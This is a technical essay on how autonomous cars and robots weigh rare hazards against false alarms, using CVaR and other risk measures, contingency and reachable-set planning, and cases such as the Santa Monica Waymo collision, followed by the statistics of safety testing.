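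Robot planners have often measured risk as the mean cost plus a multiple of the variance. This measure fails monotonicity, because it can rate a controller as riskier even when its cost is never higher. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller with costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely situations with one whose costs are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller never does worse, but its mean plus variance is higher (3.75 against 3.44) because its costs are more spread out.

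This rule's choice also depends on the units of cost. For the van, the mean plus variance is about 252 for slowing and 60 for crawling, so the car crawls. If engineers divide every cost by 100, as when converting cents to dollars, the values become 0.05 and 0.6, and the car slows instead of crawling.

### Objections to the axioms

The six axioms still allow very different behaviour, since the expected cost and the worst case both satisfy them. Majumdar and Pavone use a theorem from finance to show that every measure satisfying all six is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail fractions. Someone still has to choose the weights. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the weights from how people judge risk in the same setting, but people's judgements of very small probabilities may be a poor guide.

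Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity suit every task. In finance, holding two assets can reduce risk because one may gain when the other loses. A humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning over and another for looking away from its target, but it cannot do either task without the other, so it is unclear what their separate risks mean. Two cars with the same faulty software also provide little protection against each other's failures.

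Another problem is that a planner using CVaR can change its plan even when its new observations are unsurprising. Suppose 1 street in 100 has a parked van, and the planner uses the mean of the worst 0.5 percent of outcomes.

| Decision about passing a van | Keep speed | Slow down | Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before turning into the street | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Once a van is in view | 2,000 | 102 | 60 |

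Before the turn, the best plan is to slow down if there is a van. When the van appears, the best plan changes to crawling, even though the original plan already allowed for a van. A planner that minimises expected cost would choose to slow down for the van both before the turn and after the van appears.

Majumdar and Pavone's remedy is to apply a risk measure at each step to the immediate cost plus the measured risk of everything that follows. This keeps decisions consistent over time, but they admit the resulting number is hard to interpret. The method can also be very cautious. If the risk measure can inflate a probability by a factor of 100 at each step, a sequence of two unlikely events can count as 10,000 times more probable than it is.

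Santos, Righi and Horta (2022), in *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures*, review a deeper conflict between the first five axioms and consistency over time. A measure that satisfies both must be an expected loss, though possibly under altered probabilities. Applying CVaR step by step therefore breaks comonotone additivity for the trip as a whole, even though each step satisfies it. They also explain that forecasts of most such measures are hard to compare. A scoring rule can rank two forecasts of an average against what happened, but no such rule exists for CVaR on its own.

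CVaR is also hard to optimise over a long sequence of decisions, because the best action can depend on the losses so far as well as on the current state. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, report that optimising a simulated stormwater system took 136 hours for CVaR and 10 minutes for a different risk-averse measure, although their code was not written for speed. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that a popular method of splitting CVaR optimisation into smaller problems over time can miss the best policy. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) investigates the causes of such failures.

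*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) avoids the difficulty by applying CVaR only to the cost of each step and adding up the results. Existing planners can use this without a new algorithm, but the sum may underestimate the risk of a whole trip when bad steps tend to occur together.

### Whether to give the worst outcomes extra weight

Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a car's average behaviour is not to crash. This is not quite a fair criticism of using expected cost, which already makes the car slow down for a 1-in-1,000 chance of a pedestrian because the harm is so large. They reply that adjusting the costs to get cautious behaviour can become "cost function hacking", but choosing a tail fraction is also an adjustment, and the van example shows how much can depend on it.

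The case for expected cost is stronger for a fleet than for a single trip. If a company's cars pass a million vans and the hazards are independent, the bad luck on individual passes averages out. Even in the worst 1 percent of cases, the average cost per pass would be about 10.8 for keeping speed and 2.54 for slowing, very close to the expected costs.

A better reason to use CVaR is that errors in the probabilities do not average out across cars, because every car has the same software. Every measure that satisfies the first four axioms equals the highest expected cost over some set of alternative probabilities. For CVaR at 1 percent, the set includes every distribution in which no outcome is more than 100 times as probable as the planner estimated. That allowance is reasonable if the step-out could plausibly be 100 times as likely as estimated. Engineers could choose the percentage by checking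 how wrong their past estimates have been, rather than using 1 or 5 percent by convention.

Even this allowance does nothing for a hazard that an earlier stage has deleted, because a hundred times zero is still zero.

### Planners that use tail risk

Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, apply CVaR to a common failure of mobile robots. A robot enters a doorway that is clear now, but a moving obstacle blocks it a moment later. Their planner repeats these steps:

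1. Assign a probability to each of several simple models of how nearby obstacles move, such as standing still, yielding or moving aggressively. Raise the probability of models that predicted the latest observation well, but never let any fall to zero.
2. Draw a set of short futures from these models.
3. Give each possible speed and direction a score equal to its average progress minus a multiple of the CVaR of its collision risk.
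4. Pass the best one to a safety filter, which checks the distance to nearby obstacles and can substitute a safer movement.

The minimum probability in step 1 keeps unlikely models from being pruned. But in some versions the planner samples futures only from the most probable models, which can exclude the unlikely ones again.

Han and Zhu tested the planner in 60 simulated runs through narrow passages with moving obstacles.

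| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR with safety filter (RCSP) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average risk with safety filter | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| CVaR without safety filter | 18.3% | 46.7% | 35.0% |

The results for CVaR and average risk differ by a single run, which is very weak evidence for CVaR. The safety filter made a far larger difference. On DynaBARN, a public benchmark, RCSP reached the goal in 80 percent of runs, compared with 97 and 93 percent for two established planners. RCSP also took about half a second per decision, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel more than 7 metres.

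CVaR can also lead to poor choices when it is estimated from few samples. *RiSE-Drive* (2026), which ranks driving paths partly by CVaR, rounds the number of tail samples up to a whole number, as Han and Zhu do. With 20 samples, the worst 1 percent is therefore the single worst sample. In the parked van example, the car keeps its speed if no sample contains a step-out. Otherwise, it compares costs of 10,000 for keeping its speed, 502 for slowing and 60 for crawling, so it crawls. It never chooses slowing, although slowing has the lowest expected cost and the lowest true CVaR. Weighted samples, as in importance sampling, would avoid this problem.

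*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) applies CVaR to the distance between the car and other road users, averaging the smallest predicted distances. This avoids assigning a numerical value to harm, but it treats 20 centimetres from a parked car the same as 20 centimetres from a cyclist.

Shao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving*, compared three ways to combine the risks of several predicted movements. They calculated each movement's risk as collision probability times harm. The planner used either the risk of the most likely movement, the probability-weighted average risk, or the highest risk of any movement. They tested these methods on about 400 traffic scenarios with their own predictor, which outputs four movements, and with an older predictor,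 Trajectron++.

| Risk used by the planner | Collisions, own predictor | Collisions, Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely movement | 14.3% | 25.8% |
| Weighted average | 14.1% | 25.3% |
| Highest of any movement | 12.5% | 19.5% |

Using the weighted average prevented only one or two more collisions than using the most likely movement. Using the highest risk was clearly better with Trajectron++ and slightly better with the new predictor, and the car also reached its target more often with both. These results do not show that worst-case planning is generally best, because the highest risk among a few learned movements is much milder than a true worst case, and those movements would probably not include a 1-in-1,000 step-out.

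The gain also disappeared when Shao and colleagues combined five copies of their predictor, each trained on a different sample of the data. The collision rate was 7.8 percent when they averaged the five risks and 8.3 percent when they used the highest. Better predictions reduced collisions much more than the choice of risk measure did.

### Who bears the risk

All of these measures add everyone's losses together before comparing plans. When the car slows for the van, the passengers bear most of the loss as delay, drivers behind have a slightly higher risk of a rear-end collision, and the pedestrian gets nearly all the benefit. If the designers gave the passengers' delay ten times as much weight, the break-even probability would rise from 1 in 4,750 to 1 in 475, and the car would keep its speed. A company has some incentive to do this because the passengers are its customers.

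A law-invariant risk measure does not account for who bears the danger. It assigns the same risk to any two plans with the same probabilities of the same total losses, even if one endangers only a child at the roadside and the other endangers only the car's passengers. Many people would see a moral difference, since the passengers chose to travel and benefit from the trip.

A formula for collision harm in Wei and Wang (2024), *Intention-based and Risk-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Complex Traffic Scenarios*, shows how unequal the danger is. It estimates the harm to road user A from A's sudden change of speed:

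Δ*v* = *m*B/(*m*A + *m*B) × √(*v*A² + *v*B² − 2*v*A*v*B cos θ),

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and θ is the angle of the collision. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h.

Wei and Wang add up the total risk, the average difference in risk between road users, and the risk in the worst case. The second term is meant to stop a planner from putting disproportionate risk on pedestrians and cyclists to reduce the total, but it can also favour a plan that raises one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose one plan has a risk of 1 for the passenger and 3 for the pedestrian, while another has a risk of 3 for both. The first two terms add up to 3 for the first plan and 1.5 for the second, so they favour the second plan, even though it is worse for the passenger and no better for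 the pedestrian. Giving extra weight to harm to pedestrians would protect them without this effect.

Wei and Wang included these terms in the training loss for a motion predictor, and they report that it was more accurate than earlier models. That accuracy does not show whether a car using its predictions would distribute risk more fairly.

### Why most crash alarms are false

Even with a suitable risk measure, a car has to decide how strongly to respond to a warning that is probably wrong. Suppose a crash follows 1 moment in 10,000 unless the car acts. A predictor raises the alarm before 86 percent of crashes and at 1 percent of safe moments. In a million moments:

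- 100 lead to a crash, and the predictor raises the alarm for 86 of them.
- 999,900 are safe, and the predictor raises the alarm at 9,999 of them.

Only 86 of the 10,085 alarms (0.85 percent) are correct. The 86 percent figure comes from the world model trained on accident videos, and a useful warning would have to come earlier than that model's, which is half a second before impact.

The best response depends on the penalty for each option. The table uses the penalties from the van example and adds emergency braking, which has a penalty of 200 and the same remaining harm as slowing (500).

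| Response to an alarm | Expected cost | Break-even probability against keeping speed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 85 | – |
| Slow down | 6.3 | 0.02% |
| Emergency braking | 204 | 2.1% |

Slowing is clearly worthwhile even though more than 99 percent of the alarms are false. Emergency braking is worse than ignoring the alarm, and would be better only if engineers reduced the false alarm rate from 1 to 0.4 percent without missing more crashes.

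A second alarm can provide the missing evidence. If errors in successive frames were independent, a second consecutive alarm would raise the probability of a crash from 0.85 percent to about 43 percent. Successive frames usually share errors, so the real increase would be smaller. The evidence gained from a second alarm is the best argument for a short delay before hard braking, but Uber's software in Tempe suppressed braking for one second and did not slow the car during that time.

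### Graded responses

With the costs above, emergency braking is never better than slowing, because it leaves the same harm and costs more. It becomes useful when the hazard is too close for gentle braking to do much. Suppose that slowing would now leave a harm of 5,000, emergency braking would leave 500, and there is no time to reduce the speed to a crawl. The best response then depends on the probability as follows:

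- Below 0.04 percent, keep speed.
- Between 0.04 and 4.4 percent, slow down.
- Above 4.4 percent, brake hard.

A car that can only brake hard or do nothing must either ignore every hazard with a probability below about 2.1 percent or brake hard for many false alarms. If it can also slow gently, it can act on weak evidence and save hard braking for strong evidence. Slowing also shortens the stopping distance, which gives the sensors more time to confirm or rule out the hazard. Branching plans, which prepare a separate continuation for each outcome, can make this early caution even less disruptive.

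Mild responses still add up. If the car in the alarm example makes one decision per second, it will slow down about once every 100 seconds, nearly always for no reason. Passengers would notice, and drivers behind might start to follow more closely or overtake.

### Phantom braking

Phantom braking is sudden braking by a car for a hazard that does not exist. In 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking in Tesla cars. It closed the evaluation of 695,000 vehicles on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

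The decision suggests that the direct danger from these events was limited, but it does not show that false braking does little harm. It can frighten passengers, and drivers may switch off a system they no longer trust, which also removes its protection against real hazards. These cars also had a human driver who could press the accelerator, whereas a driverless car that brakes for a shadow has nobody on board to correct it.

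Regulators also have to decide how much automatic braking to require. NHTSA has moved to extend the deadline for mandatory automatic emergency braking by two years (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

### The freezing robot problem

Excessive caution can also stop a machine from moving at all. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010. A robot in a crowd predicts where each person might go, and the region of possible positions grows the further ahead it predicts. Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide, and after two seconds each could be up to a metre to either side of their expected position. Together, these regions can fill the width of the corridor. If the robot must avoid every possible position, it has no path and stops, although people walk through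 such corridors all the time.

Predicting each person's movements more accurately does not fully solve the problem. In a dense crowd, there may be no gap unless people move aside, and a robot that predicts each person separately does not account for this. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people together, so that the robot can expect others to make room.

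Assuming that people will cooperate with a robot reintroduces a rare hazard, because someone looking at a phone may not make room. The robot therefore has to assign some probability to a person walking straight on, and move slowly enough to stop.

Worst-case scoring makes a robot more likely to freeze. Han and Zhu chose CVaR partly because one extreme sampled future can determine a worst-case score, causing the robot to brake, hesitate, take a long detour or never finish its route. Akella and colleagues describe the same risk for a rescue robot that cannot find an acceptable path through rubble. Stopping can still cause harm in that case, since a victim may be waiting for help.

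Worst-case reasoning is less restrictive when engineers use it only to preserve an escape. In the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trains neural networks to approximate reachability analysis, which separates states with a safe way out from those in which a collision is unavoidable. A robot can then move freely as long as a safe way out remains. In simulations and experiments with ground and flying robots, this avoided collisions better than methods based only on distance. The safe region still depends on how the obstacles are assumed to move, and if the assumed movements are too extreme, the region disappears and the robot freezes again.

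### How ACAS X prices alerts

Aircraft collision avoidance is a working example of the tradeoff between rare harm and false alarms. TCAS, the system on today's airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and it relies largely on hand-written rules. ACAS X, a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored as a successor to TCAS, gives the same kind of advice but chooses it by minimising an expected cost.

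The designers assign a very large cost to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They assign much smaller costs to issuing an alert, strengthening it or reversing it. The method works as follows:

1. Describe an encounter by a few quantities, such as the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds and the time until the aircraft are close horizontally.
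2. Model how both aircraft might move, including pilots who respond late or differently from the advice.
3. Work backwards from the end of the encounter to calculate the expected cost of each possible piece of advice in each state, assuming that later advice will also be the best available. Store the results in a table.
4. In flight, estimate the probability of each state from the sensors about once a second, average the stored costs and choose the advice with the lowest result.

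As a simplified example, suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01. An alert is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of a near-collision by more than 1 percentage point compared with waiting. Waiting is often better early in an encounter, because the other aircraft may turn away and the system can still issue an alert a second later. Unlike a fixed alarm threshold, the calculation in step 3 includes the value of the information gained by waiting.

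Designers don't measure the harm of an alert directly, but adjust the penalties assigned to alerts and other outcomes, simulate very large numbers of encounters, and check both the collision risk and the number of unnecessary alerts. This makes the compromise between the two explicit, so regulators and pilots can dispute it before the system flies.

Cars could use the same approach, but the calculation is much harder. Most aircraft encounters involve two aircraft and a few possible instructions, so the designers can calculate the table in advance. A busy street has dozens of road users, hidden areas and objects that the car cannot identify, so a table covering every combination would be far too large. A car therefore has to calculate most of these values while driving, from a small number of sampled futures.

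## Planning for the likely future while keeping a safe way out

ACAS X often delays an alert because it can still issue one a second later, when it has more information. A car can also decide what to do now and leave the next decision open by using a contingency plan, which has a shared first stretch and a separate continuation for each way the situation may turn out.

*RACP* (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an oncoming driver at a junction who may either yield or turn left across the car's path. A planner that must use a single path for both cases has to brake. A contingency planner only needs the first second or two of its path to suit both, because by then it should be clear what the other driver is doing.

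### How a contingency plan works

1. Group the predicted futures by the response they require, such as "the other driver yields" and "the other driver turns".
2. Estimate the branching time, which is when the sensors should be able to tell the groups apart.
3. Propose a shared stretch up to that time and check that it is safe in every group.
4. Plan a continuation for each group from the end of the shared stretch. If any group has no safe continuation, reject the shared stretch.
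5. Among the remaining plans, choose the one with the lowest value of

   cost of the shared stretch + Σ *p*(future) × cost of its continuation.

6. Drive the first part of the shared stretch, update the predictions and start again.

Step 4 protects against rare hazards. A future with a probability of 1 in 1,000 may hardly change the sum in step 5, but the planner still has to reject any shared stretch that would make a collision unavoidable in that future.

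Suppose the oncoming driver may turn and block the road 40 metres ahead. The car is travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 6 m/s² after a short delay, as the EU regulation assumes. The table shows what happens if the driver turns, depending on how long the car takes to recognise the turn.

| Shared stretch | Car recognises the turn after 1.5 s | Car recognises the turn after 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 50 km/h | Collision at 8 km/h | Collision at 34 km/h |
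| Slow gently to 45 km/h | Stops with 4.1 m to spare | Collision at 18 km/h |
| Slow at 1.5 m/s² until the turn is clear | Stops with 6.7 m to spare | Stops with 2.6 m to spare |

Slowing by 5 km/h is enough to avoid the collision if the car recognises the turn after 1.5 seconds. If the other driver yields, slowing delays the car by only about a quarter of a second. But if the plan assumes that recognition takes 1.5 seconds and it actually takes 2, the car collides at 18 km/h. Overestimating the recognition time is much less serious, because the car just slows down a little more than necessary.

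Mustafa and colleagues describe two earlier ways to set the branching time. The first uses offline analysis to find the latest time the car could still be uncertain. This is safe if the analysis covers the other driver's worst behaviour, but it is hard to extend to several road users. The second keeps the plan shared until the predicted futures are more than a set distance apart. That distance needs to reflect what the sensors can distinguish, since a noisy tracker may not be able to tell apart two paths separated by half a metre.

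Contingency planning can also lower the cost of precautions. In the parked-van example, slowing costs 2 if nobody steps out. If slowing only until the car could see past the van reduced that cost to 1, it would be worthwhile when the probability of somebody stepping out was above 1 in 9,500, instead of 1 in 4,750.

### Updating the branches in RACP

RACP does not rely entirely on a correct branching time, because after each observation it raises the probability of the intentions that best predicted each driver's new position, much as Han and Zhu's planner does for moving obstacles. These updated probabilities replace the fixed ones in step 5. In one overtaking example, the other vehicle could keep its speed, slow down or change lanes. The planner gave "keep its speed" a probability of 63 percent, so it chose a shared stretch that mainly suited that case and kept continuations for the other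 two.

The planner starts by treating all intentions as equally likely. This prevents it from dropping an unusual one too early, but it can greatly overstate the probability of a rare one. With two possible intentions, a step-out that happens 1 time in 1,000 would start at 50 percent, high enough to make crawling past the van the best choice.

RACP also limits risk, which it defines as collision probability times severity. Severity is the sudden change in the other road user's speed, and risks further in the future count for less. The planner rejects a path if the risk from any one road user at any one moment exceeds the limit. It does not add the risks together, so it could overlook the combined danger from the three people near the van. The shared stretch is also not strictly safe in every predicted future, because the risk from a sufficiently unlikely movement stays within the limit.

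With several road users, RACP considers every combination of their intentions, so five vehicles with three possible intentions each give 243 combinations. Mustafa and colleagues tested the planner in simulated overtaking, T-junction and intersection scenarios, with traffic moving as the planner drove. This is a better test than replaying recordings, but it does not show whether the planner can recognise real drivers' intentions in time.

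### Hazards the sensors cannot see

A contingency planner can watch an oncoming car for signs of a turn, but it gets no such signs from a person hidden behind a van. It can only prepare for two possible observations, that the hidden area is empty or that somebody emerges from it.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) collects evidence that blocked views are a practical problem for autonomous cars. Apple's 2023 report to California's motor vehicle department listed 11 cases in which a safety driver had to take over because something blocked the sensors' view. Between October 2023 and April 2024, driverless Waymo cars collided with a car hidden by a bus, a cyclist hidden by a delivery truck, and a turning vehicle hidden by an SUV. The injuries were minor.

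There are three main ways to represent someone who may be hidden. To compare them, suppose a 4.5-metre-long car is travelling at 50 km/h, 12 metres from the front of a parked van. Anyone behind the van would have to walk 1 metre to reach the car's path.

**Assumed road users.** The planner places an imaginary person at the edge of the car's view and treats them like any other road user. This works with an ordinary planner, but the result depends on the speed assigned to the person. At 3 km/h, they would take 1.2 seconds to reach the car's path. The car would just have passed by then, so the planner would not slow down. But a child running at 10 km/h would reach the path in less than 0.4 seconds, and the car would hit them.

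**Probabilities.** The planner estimates how likely someone is to be hidden from view and weighs the possible harm against the drawbacks of slowing. The estimate could come from a tracker's map of undetected objects or from records of similar streets. This is the only one of the three methods that directly distinguishes a van outside a school from one on an empty industrial estate. Nyberg and colleagues object that planners of this kind usually rely on sampling and handle rare events poorly. Importance sampling reduces this problem.

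The planner calculates the reachable set, which is every position a hidden person could reach. If the only limit is a maximum speed, after *t* seconds the person could be anywhere within *v*max × *t* of the hidden area, except where something blocks the way. This set covers both a slow walker and a running child, so the planner doesn't need to list them separately. The car must be able to stop before it meets this region, or already be past it. If someone could suddenly appear in its path 12 metres ahead, the car can drive no faster than about 38 km/h.

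| Method | What its safety depends on |
|---|---|
| Assumed road users | No real person behaves more dangerously than the imaginary ones |
| Probabilities | The estimates are roughly right; even then, the method accepts some collisions |
| Reachable sets | Nobody exceeds the assumed limits, the sensors miss nobody in plain view, and the car brakes as expected |

Reachable sets give the strongest guarantee, but they ignore probability, so they can make a planner too cautious, like any worst-case method. Planners can reduce this caution by using stored observations. If an area was empty before it became hidden, and the car's sensors have covered every way in since then without detecting anyone entering, the area is still empty. If one way in was out of view, however, a person running at 10 km/h could cross a 4-metre area in 1.4 seconds, so the earlier observation is soon out of date. Stored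 observations also don't rule out people who were inside the van all along.

### A planner that combines prediction with reachable sets

Nyberg and colleagues use the likely future to choose an efficient plan and the reachable sets to make sure that the car can always stop. Their planner starts again every 0.2 seconds and looks 5 seconds ahead:

1. Generate 128 possible speed profiles for the next stretch.
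2. Apply the "hope" condition. Assume that visible vehicles move as predicted and that nobody emerges from the hidden area, and reject any profile that leads to a collision.
3. Apply the "prepare" condition. Calculate every position that a visible or hidden road user could reach, and reject a profile if the car could not brake safely at the end of it.
4. Sort the remaining profiles into 32 groups by speed, keep the cheapest in each group, and extend these with further profiles. Repeat until the tree has five levels.
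5. Follow the cheapest complete plan. If none remains, carry out the emergency stop that the planner checked in the previous cycle.

Step 4 prunes some of the car's options but keeps every hazard. The cost in step 5 penalizes only jerk and departures from the target speed in the hoped-for future, so it does not depend on the probability of a hidden vehicle.

The guarantee follows by induction. The car starts with a safe stop available and accepts a new plan only if that plan also ends with a safe stop available. Otherwise, it uses the stop it already has. The guarantee holds only if the calculated sets contain everything other road users might do. In practice, the sets include only behavior that follows certain traffic rules, and Nyberg and colleagues claim protection only against hidden road users who comply with those rules. If the rules excluded crossing away from a crosswalk, the guarantee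 would not have covered the pedestrian in Tempe.

The method also assumes perfect detection of everything in view. If a detector misses a half-hidden pedestrian, the planner treats that space as empty. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating a margin around each hidden area as hidden too. This would help with people near those areas but not with someone the detector misses in the open.

### Why the planner has to anticipate its safety filter

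Engineers can add a safety filter to an existing planner that replaces unsafe plans with a fallback manoeuvre. The filter can prevent collisions even if the planner does not account for hidden road users. Nyberg and colleagues argue that a filter alone is not enough for good driving, because the planner will keep choosing speeds that the filter must override.

They tested this in a simulation of one car approaching the crest of a hill. The crest reduced how far the car could see from 50 to 15 metres. The road beyond was clear in one version, and a stationary vehicle was hidden there in the other.

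| Planner | Road clear | Stationary vehicle beyond the crest |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for hidden vehicles | Stays close to the target speed | Cannot stop in time |
| Same planner with a safety filter | Brakes hard after about 2 seconds, then accelerates rapidly until the filter intervenes again | Brakes hard and just stops in time |
| Planner that anticipates the filter | Slows down early; the filter does not intervene | Stops in time |

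The settings show why anticipation helps. The car could brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so with 15 metres of visible road it could stop only from speeds up to about 11.3 m/s (41 km/h). It started at 14 m/s and had 35 metres before its view shortened to 15 metres, so gentle braking at about 1 m/s² from the start would have been enough. The planner with the added filter kept tracking its target speed of 15 m/s until only emergency braking was safe.

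The test supports the argument about filters but provides little evidence about real traffic. Nyberg and colleagues report speed and acceleration curves for a single lane, but no collision rates or computing times. They also assume that every other vehicle is ahead and never moves towards the car. On a narrow road, an oncoming driver beyond the crest would also need room to stop, so 41 km/h would be too fast.

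Calculating reachable sets for every branch takes a lot of computation. Nyberg and colleagues propose using the exact filter for the current decision and a learned approximation for later ones. Derajić's neural networks for robots are approximations of this kind. They start with the distance to the nearest obstacle and subtract a learned correction for the robot's speed, direction and limited ability to brake or turn. The correction can never be negative, so even a badly trained network cannot mark the space occupied by a known obstacle as safe. But it could make the correction too small and let the robot get too close to avoid a collision.

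### When stopping is dangerous

Mustafa and colleagues criticise planners that rely on an emergency manoeuvre, because a safe manoeuvre for the next few seconds does not guarantee that there will be another afterwards. Nyberg and colleagues avoid this problem by having the car brake to a standstill, which works only if the car is still safe once it has stopped.

A driver following too closely may not be able to stop in time. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 15 metres apart. If the front car brakes hard and the driver behind brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later, the cars collide, because the second driver needed a gap of 22.5 metres. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reports that another driver rear-ended a Waymo car that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. The driver received a citation for following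 too closely. Legal fault does not change the physical risk, so a planner should include the traffic behind when it compares ways to stop.

Where a car stops also matters. It should not stop on a railway crossing, and if it stops in a junction it may block an ambulance. Robotaxis blocked streets in San Francisco during a power outage, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. This kind of failure can affect many cars at once.

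A system therefore needs several fallbacks, such as stopping in its lane, pulling over, or continuing until it has cleared a junction. Each has its own requirements. Pulling over, for example, requires free space at the roadside and confirmation that nobody is under the car. The Cruise robotaxi did not have that confirmation in 2023. If no path satisfies RACP's limits, RACP selects the lowest-risk path that the vehicle can physically follow. This is more flexible than always braking, but it does not guarantee safety. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so its fallback might be to circle or fly to a landing site.

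The system also has to decide when it is safe to move again. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating 2,895 Waymo vehicles because some slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then passed them. In one case in Austin, Texas, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix. NHTSA has yet to establish the cause, but driving on too soon carries the same danger as branching too early, because the bus may still hide a child when the road looks clear.

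### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report based partly on video, the car had just dropped off a passenger and was travelling at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round the front of it and quickly crossed the road behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The car braked but hit her with the front right of its body. She reported minor injuries.

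The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, reports that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in these conditions, how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, and what this one did after the impact.

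According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report notes that this comparison is hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video. Waymo (2026) has since introduced a newer model, developed with TU Delft, of how a careful, competent driver avoids collisions.

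Waymo's comparison supports the claim that its car reacted quickly. But if the imagined driver was also travelling at 17 mph, the comparison does not answer NHTSA's question, because a careful person might have driven more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school.

A slightly lower speed could have let the car stop before reaching the girl. Under the EU regulation's braking assumptions, a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph covers about 6.1 metres after detecting the hazard, and would need about 6.7 metres to stop. From 16 mph it would stop in just under 6.1 metres, and from 15 mph in about 5.4. Assuming stronger braking of 8 m/s² gives almost the same result for the highest speed from which the car could stop in time. This calculation is rough because it relies on Waymo's figure for the impact speed and assumes that the girl would have appeared at the same distance from a slower car.

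A planner using reachable sets for hidden people would have had to drive slowly enough to stop for someone emerging between the queuing vehicles, provided that its assumed traffic rules allowed for a child crossing there. Remembering who had walked behind the vehicles would not have helped, because the girl came out of one of them. A planner that used probabilities could have treated the time of day, the queue and the other children as signs that someone was more likely to step out. The published accounts do not show which of these methods, if any, Waymo's software used.

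After the impact, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to the NTSB, a remote assistance worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. This was safer than the Cruise robotaxi's automatic attempt to pull over, because a person had assessed the situation before the car moved again.

Neither federal investigation has a published outcome. NTSB was still determining the probable cause when it released its preliminary report on 3 March 2026. Claims Journal mentioned NHTSA's investigation on 9 November without reporting a result.

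## Testing whether rare hazards are handled

Regulators, insurers and city officials usually have to judge an automated vehicle by its crash record, and perhaps the developer's test results, without seeing its software. How much they can learn from the crash record depends on how often a hazard has had the chance to cause harm.

### What a clean record shows

If an event has probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without the event, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. For example, 3,000 passes of parked vans without hitting anyone show only that a car probably hits someone less than once in 1,000 passes.

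*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), concluded that demonstrating a fleet's rate of road deaths through test driving could take billions of miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Showing a modest improvement on human drivers takes far more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles for a 20 percent improvement. At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 55 deaths over that distance, and a fleet that was 20 percent safer would have about 44. Chance alone could easily change the fleet's total by 10, so the two totals are only just distinguishable.

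### Robotaxi mileage and deaths

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table shows the 95 percent upper bound on its fatal crash rate for different numbers of fatal crashes, calculated with the Poisson distribution, which suits small counts. For comparison, NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts the US death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles.

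| Fatal crashes so far | Upper bound after 271.3 million miles | Miles needed for a bound of 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 per 100 million miles | 272 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 431 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 572 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 705 million |

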